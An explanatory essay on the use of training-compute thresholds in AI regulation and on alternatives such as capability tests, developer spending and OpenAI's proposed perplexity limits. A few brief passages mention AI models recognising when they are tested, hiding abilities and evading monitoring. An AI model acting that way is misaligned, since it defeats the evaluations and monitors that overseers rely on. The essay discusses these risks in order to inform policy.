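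Anson Ho reviewed the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and settled on an efficiency gain of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" because few models have a known compute total, developers tune models to do well on popular tests, and the statistical methods often assume that every laboratory is equally efficient. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on the MMLU test. Ho's calculation from OpenAI's models gives a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

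The word "algorithmic" may also be misleading. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho suspects that better training data accounts for much of the gain.

Scale could account for much of the rest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) explains about 3,360-fold of a supposed 22,000-fold gain over about a decade, at 2023 compute budgets. The switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, contributed 352-fold. Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data contributed 3.7-fold, and a group of other improvements contributed 2.6-fold.

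The gain from transformers grew with the size of the training run, from about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the figures for large models are long extrapolations. But if the pattern holds, developers with little compute benefit less from new methods than the headline rates imply.

### What can a fixed amount of compute achieve?

A legislator who sets a fixed compute threshold needs to know how capable a model just below it can be, and how quickly that changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this change as the rise in capability at the same compute. It also measures the fall in compute needed for the same capability.

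*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this question. The researchers combined results for about 5,000 open models with their own tests of about 2,000 more. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute (the compute used in the first and usually largest stage of training). They then checked whether models from the following period exceeded that score more often than expected.

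| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Did the limit hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Mostly, after an early shift |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
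| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

The periods were short, three of them only three months long. But when Zhang and colleagues tested separate models released up to March 2026, the limits mostly held for those too, with mathematics again the main exception. The estimates based on compute predicted the next period's best scores with about 21% less error than a flat limit that ignored compute. Compute therefore helped predict what developers could achieve, though the improvement was modest.

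Zhang and colleagues also tested whether small models are catching up and found that it depended on the subject. The attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of each increase probably came from training small models on more text, which also takes more compute.

These results are hard to reconcile with a general efficiency gain of tenfold a year, which should have raised the limits on all six benchmarks. Most likely, recent gains have been mostly in reasoning, while knowledge still depends heavily on scale. Much hacking resembles mathematics in that a program can check whether an attempt worked, so the compute needed for dangerous hacking ability may fall faster than the compute needed for broad knowledge. However, the study did not test hacking, and it derived the benchmark limits from open models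 rather than the most advanced closed ones.

### How long does a fixed threshold keep its meaning?

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability halves every *h* months. After *t* months, the capability that once took C operations takes:

C × (1/2)^(t/h)

President Biden's order set its threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, about 37 months before December 2026. With a halving time of eight months, the compute now needed for what 10^26 operations could achieve then is:

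10^26 × (1/2)^(37/8) ≈ 4 × 10^24

On this assumption, a developer could match a model from the top of the 2023 scale without reaching even the European threshold of 10^25. The result is very sensitive to the rate:

| Gain per year | Halving time | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold | Compute now needed for what 10^26 achieved in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 40 months | 1.2 × 10^25 |
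| 3 times | 7.6 months | 25 months | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 12 months | 8 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 2 months | 7 months | 3 × 10^20 |

The rates in the bottom two rows can't be right for general ability. At tenfold a year, a model trained with about a quarter of GPT-3's compute would now outperform GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At sixtyfold, a single H100 could train such a model in about ten days. These rates may be accurate for particular skills over a year or two, but that doesn't justify projecting them across three years and every kind of task. A threefold annual gain is a more cautious assumption for planning, but even at that rate, the compute needed to reach the ability a threshold was set to catch falls tenfold in about two years.

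According to *The Closing Window*, this could first force governments to lower their thresholds and then let developers train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Controls on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer GPU were enough to train such a model.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. As training becomes more efficient, a government that wants to catch every model above a fixed level of danger has to keep lowering the threshold. A government that wants to examine only the leading models has to raise it, because the largest training runs keep growing. A single threshold therefore cannot serve both purposes for long.

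### Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training loss does not reflect this second stage of training. In his comparison of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The later o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

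This is a serious problem for any count that covers only pre-training, as many public estimates do. It is a smaller problem for a law like SB 53, which also counts reinforcement learning, because o3's total would then be higher than GPT-4o's. OpenAI has not published how much higher, so outsiders cannot tell whether reinforcement learning produced more capability per operation than extra pre-training would have.

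Inference compute, the operations a finished model uses to produce its answers, is a harder case. A model can often solve a more difficult problem if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and a program picks the best. Suppose that a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 100 attempts at a problem and writes 100,000 tokens in each:

2 × (100 × 10^9) × (100 × 100,000) = 2 × 10^18 FLOP

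Using 10^26 operations would take 50 million such problems, each costing only a few dollars at the prices Jack Clark assumed for training. The user also chooses how much to spend, often long after the developer has calculated the total training compute.

Pistillo and colleagues report that many techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase would. With a twentyfold gain, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European threshold, would perform like one trained with 10^26.

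In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that the American and European thresholds don't cover inference compute. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length, though these figures are an illustration rather than a measurement. Ansari also lists other ways to build a strong model below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones and enlarging a trained model. All of these weaken Heim's argument that a developer can't cut training compute without losing capability. Even so, Ansari thinks thresholds remain useful for a first check.

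Distillation can further reduce a model's own training compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that learned from a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities but took only 3% of the compute. A filter should still catch the larger model, which the developer has to train first. This offers little protection if the smaller model comes from a different company or country, because its developer may need only the larger model's answers and does not have to copy its safeguards.

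### Does more capability mean more risk?

Hooker imagines two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold puts them in the same category, although the one with safety training presents much less risk. Risk also depends on the system around a model. Web search, software tools and other models can help it do things it couldn't do alone, and they add little or nothing to its training compute.

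Specialised scientific models are the clearest cases of high risk at low compute. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. Researchers changed its goal from finding the least toxic molecules to finding the most toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. Someone would still have to make the compounds, but a program like this uses far too little compute to reach any threshold set for general models.

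The lower American threshold for biological models had the opposite problem. According to Hooker, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold, and many others came within a factor of ten. Hooker thought these models did not appear much riskier than earlier ones, though this was a judgement and not a test result. Hooker also found a loophole. The threshold applied only to models trained primarily on biological sequences, so a developer could keep such data below half of the total and be subject to the much higher general threshold instead.

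Heim's argument for the second link is more general. More capable models tend to attract more users, who rely on them for more important work, and criminals can do more with them. This argument is reasonable for general-purpose models, which laws like SB 53 mainly target. It does not show how quickly risk rises with capability, or that a model becomes dangerous at any particular level of compute.

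### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who helped write the 2020 papers on scaling laws and GPT-3, said that outsiders had overestimated how much compute the company uses to train its Claude models. Most of those it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP, under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 (2025). Some took considerably less. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms rather than more compute alone. He also said that compute was a less accurate guide to progress at the frontier than people expected.

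McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic calculates them. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, he later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. It is unclear whether the figure also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train larger models that smaller ones learned from. Either could make a large difference if Anthropic relies heavily on distillation. "Most" also allows for exceptions, and a commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26.

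Anthropic had some incentive to make the claim, because it makes the company look efficient and supports its proposal for a lower federal threshold of 10^25. But Anthropic expects that threshold to affect it more than most developers, and revealing even a rough limit helps its competitors. McCandlish acknowledged this drawback but thought the disclosure was worthwhile. The basic claim is therefore credible, although its exact meaning depends on what Anthropic counted.

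If the figure follows SB 53's method of counting, most Claude models from 2026 fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. This is the most direct evidence so far that a threshold of 10^26 operations can miss leading models. McCandlish also blamed the threshold for SB 53's failure to cover the Hugging Face hack, although the law's definition of harm is enough to explain that failure.

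The disclosure does not mean that compute no longer matters to Anthropic. At Clark's 2023 prices, 10^26 operations would cost at most about $210 million, roughly 2% of what Josh You estimates the company spends on computing and infrastructure each quarter. The rest of that spending includes the experiments researchers need to find more efficient methods, so an efficient final run can depend on a lot of compute that is not counted in its total.

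Companies across the industry are evidently building for far more than the occasional large training run. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and the largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, that data centre could perform 10^26 operations in less than two days.

### Filter, measure of risk or speedometer?

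Training compute is still useful as a first filter. A general-purpose model above 10^26 operations is very likely to be among the more capable ones, and the test is easy to apply before release. Falling below the threshold is much weaker evidence of safety than it was in 2023, which matters most in places like California, where officials cannot designate smaller models. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one based on a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. A moving threshold would keep up with the technology better, but developers could not know the year's cutoff before training, which would remove one of the main advantages of using compute.

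Training compute is a poor measure of a particular model's risk. Training Falcon 180B took five times as much compute as training Llama 3 8B, but Falcon was less capable. Regulators therefore have little basis for making duties steadily stricter as compute rises. To judge a model's risk, they need to test it for dangerous abilities and check its safeguards.

Training compute is also becoming a less reliable measure of the pace of AI progress, because capabilities have not advanced as steadily as compute has grown. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index starts rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 analysis of why GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Other measures can change pace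 abruptly too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Someone watching only the size of training runs could have missed the 2024 acceleration, and could miss a larger one if AI systems take over more of the search for better methods.

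## What could be measured instead of training compute?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advised policymakers to decide first what a rule should achieve, and to make sure they could later change what a threshold measures as well as its value. It favoured compute over other measures of cost, but said compute worked best alongside another measure. Governor Newsom had asked for expert advice on AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, and the experts published the report in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Fei-Fei Li, who had helped propose the national research cloud in 2020, was one of its three leaders.

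This advice implies that different duties may need different measures. Training compute might be adequate for deciding which developers must publish a safety plan before release, while the number of users might be a better guide to which developers should report accidents.

Ideally, a developer would know the measure before training ends, outsiders could check it, nobody could easily game it, and it would follow risk closely. No candidate does well on all four:

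| Measure | Known before training ends? | Can outsiders check it? | An easy way to game it | Link to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, roughly | Cloud companies partly, the public rarely | Leave out synthetic data | Loose |
| Capability tests | Only as a forecast | Yes, with access to the model | Train for the test, or hide an ability | Close, if the tests cover the right abilities |
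| Revenue or research spending | Yes | Auditors can | Move the work to another company | Indirect |
| Number of users | No | Partly | Change who counts as a user | Close only for harms that grow with use |
| Perplexity | Yes, as training proceeds | Only with the model and the test text | Change how the model splits or predicts text | Loose |

### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests come closest to measuring risk, especially tests for a specific danger such as hacking. Their main drawback is that, before a model is finished, developers can only test early versions or forecast from smaller models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's programming score. A forecasting method that works for one kind of task may also fail for another.

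Outsiders can already track models' general ability. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1. Anthropic's internal index, evidently modelled on Epoch AI's, puts them at 142.5 and 149. The two indexes are not fully independent, but estimates of undisclosed training compute rarely agree this closely.

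A high score on public tests does not show how well a model works in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models' test scores suggest they can complete with what companies found in their own work. At a success rate of 80%, the test scores implied tasks 33 times longer than OpenAI's models managed and 41 times longer than Google's did. A regulator relying on these scores could therefore greatly overestimate what a model can do on its own.

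Tests can also miss abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are getting harder to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would make good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

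Someone also has to decide which score is too high. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) found no established process for scientists to agree on such questions, and suggested that the NeurIPS conference create one modelled on the UN's climate panel. Until such a process exists, a capability threshold would depend on the judgement of a few officials or companies, much as the threshold of 10^26 operations did.

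### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that laws apply to the largest AI developers instead of to particular models. They suggested using a company's annual spending on AI research and development to decide whether it is covered. Much of the risk depends on how a company behaves, including how it guards its models against theft and how it uses them internally before release. Rules about this behavior make more sense for whole companies than for individual models.

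A spending test also avoids most of the accounting problems with training compute. A company would not have to decide which of its models used a batch of synthetic data, or whether a fine-tuned version was a new model. Anthropic's spending would put it above any plausible limit, even though most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A test based on research spending would also cover a laboratory with rich investors but little revenue, which the revenue tests in existing laws can miss.

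However, spending does not always reflect risk. A company developing driverless cars could spend as much on AI as a language-model laboratory, so the law would still need to say what kind of AI it covers. A small company could build a dangerous model by distilling a larger one, or by training a specialised chemistry program, and stay far below any spending limit. Bommasani and colleagues were sceptical of general tests of a developer's size for similar reasons. A developer could also stay under the limit by having a partner pay for its research, though a law can count affiliated companies together.

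I think the case for regulating developers is strong for duties such as security and internal oversight, which a company needs whatever model it is working on. The case is weaker for finding dangerous models, because this approach relies on only rich companies making them.

The number of users is a better measure for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. The AI Act already treats reach as one ground for designating a model, and presumes a large effect on the European market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But a model gets users only after release, so counting them may miss a model that escapes during testing. The count could also miss an unpopular model that a single criminal uses to do great harm.

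### Combining the measures

The effect of combining two measures depends on whether a developer must meet both or only one. SB 53 imposes its main duties on developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. This exempts small companies, including any that are dangerous. If exceeding either threshold were enough, the law would cover the dangerous companies along with many harmless ones.

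Governments could also use the measures in sequence, as Heim proposed, using a compute threshold to decide which models to test. The threshold could be fairly low, because exceeding it would only trigger a test. Kumar and Manning forecast at most a few hundred models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, few enough for well-funded agencies to test. A low threshold would still miss specialised scientific models, which need separate rules based on what they do.

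Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold based on how fast its models improve. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for crossing it. Anthropic's models must be improving, or be about to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing the research and not from extra computing power. Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November 2026, and the company said a few days later that it had, based on what it expected from future models.

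Checking a trigger like this requires access to a company's internal records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, though this is better than having to rely on Anthropic's alone.

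Anthropic has since published measures of how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor these figures. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law to require evaluators with the same access as employees, along with a speed limit on AI that improves itself (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

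### How perplexity works

A small example shows how developers calculate loss and perplexity. Suppose a test text has four tokens, and just before each one the model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a confident correct prediction adds little and a surprise adds a lot:

(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 0.92) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.80

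The average, 0.80, is the loss, which developers also call log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among about 2.2 equally likely tokens.

Average loss and perplexity depend on how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose another model assigns the same total probability to the same text but splits it into five tokens. Its total loss is still 3.22, but its average loss per token falls to 0.64 and its perplexity to 1.9. The second model gets much better scores even though it predicts the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

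### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, and of one unreleased model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared standards were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

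OpenAI had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, it tested its models on internal computer code that it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main results:

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Model or expected result |
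|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| about 0.76 | A model that began producing major results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross the first limit until they had made a specific advance in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning, and would then set further limits in the same way. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for laboratories to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Rupture Brief notes that their essay did not name anyone outside the companies to verify the results.

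The proposal assumes that important new abilities appear as loss falls. That has often been true, but Pachocki wrote that he did not know which abilities would appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted with other reactions in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Hooker made much the same criticism of compute thresholds in 2024.

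Perplexity does have one clear advantage over compute. A better pre-training method might let a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations, so a compute limit would need constant lowering to keep up with such improvements, while a limit on loss would not.

### Why is the loss falling faster?

METR analysed the trend two days after OpenAI published its data. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the results for the 13 models, leaving out the unreleased one. The best fit put the bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

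The difference matters for any agreed limit, because going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one. That would leave very little time to develop new ways of monitoring AI.

The later rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pre-training for about two years and then applied two years of research at once, which would make the sharp fall in 2026 mostly delayed progress. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have included it among its explanations.

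The 2020 scaling law provides a rough check. Under that law, if compute grows fivefold a year, loss should fall by about 8% a year, which would take a model's loss from 0.99 to 0.72 in four years. OpenAI's went from 0.99 to 0.76 in roughly that time. Its progress was slower than predicted until early 2026 and faster afterwards, but fairly ordinary overall. This fits gw's explanation, although Kaplan and colleagues derived their law from web text, and a law for code could have different numbers.

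The bend could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and that OpenAI admitted having only a small amount of test code. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the company corrected for this. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the curve.

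Capability indexes do not show the same break. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They presented this as a hypothesis, in a note that METR had reviewed less closely than its usual reports. If they are right, loss could improve suddenly without test scores improving as suddenly.

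### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve, which goes back to the first Claude model in 2023. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that the curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. Each company tests its models on its own code, so readers can compare how steeply the two curves fall but not the loss levels.

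Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But apart from missing the gains from reinforcement learning, a limit on loss would have two other drawbacks, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises:

- Developers can change the result by adjusting the training or the format of the test.
- A limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

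Models with similar loss can have different abilities. In Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Loss can even rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137 to o3's 149. Mowshowitz notes that on OpenAI's own curve, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about the same loss despite being almost three years apart, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed GPT-5.2 as well.

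Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. It covered 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov adjusted their perplexity for differences in tokenizers, then fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall.

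A limit on perplexity might therefore cut the pace of progress by about half at most. The estimate is very uncertain, since progress at a fixed perplexity could be 35% to 75% of the full rate. Ivanov also warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models. If companies could no longer improve pre-training, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so a limit could slow them less than the past trend implies.

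A developer gaming a limit on perplexity would, unusually, want its model to score badly. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A regulator would notice this, but might miss a model that predicts one programming style badly. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) thinks perplexity would still be harder to game than most alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotaged its own score.

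Davidmanheim was more concerned about differences between tokenizers. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so its models would look closer to a simple limit on loss per token. Yo Shavit, who had worked out in 2023 how to inspect large training runs, replied with Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam that OpenAI had not made a specific proposal and that the scores would be easy to adjust. They were right about the adjustment, but the agreement would have to include it.

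Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that under any limit on finished models, companies would continue to find better training methods, so progress could jump when the limit ended or someone stole the methods. He preferred limits on computing power, or a required delay before companies could use new models. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) instead proposes testing in a sealed environment whether a model completes its tasks safely and stays within its permissions.

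### How does this compare with 2020?

In 2020 OpenAI published counts of training operations to support research on scaling, and three years passed before anyone proposed a legal threshold based on such totals. In 2026 OpenAI's Pachocki published the loss figures and proposed a limit in the same post. Kaplan, whose 2020 paper had made loss central to predictions about large models, now warned against relying on loss.

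Outsiders could check GPT-3's training compute by multiplying its parameters and training tokens, if they trusted those counts. They cannot repeat OpenAI's loss measurements, because the leading models and the code they were tested on are private. If OpenAI published that code, a later model could learn it during training and score far better than it should. A regulator could instead write its own secret test and run it inside each laboratory, correcting for differences between tokenizers. Ivanov has already measured open models this way from outside, and the results hardly changed between web text, code and other material.

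It is hard to say whom a limit would favor. It would restrict pre-training but not the work that follows. According to Mowshowitz, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from that later work, but its most recent gains came from pre-training. A limit per token could affect Anthropic sooner, and a broader set of measures would suit Anthropic better, since Kaplan's figures show it making large gains without lowering its loss. Anthropic wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. All three are closer to the risks than perplexity is, but the last two would be especially hard for outsiders to check without access to the laboratories.
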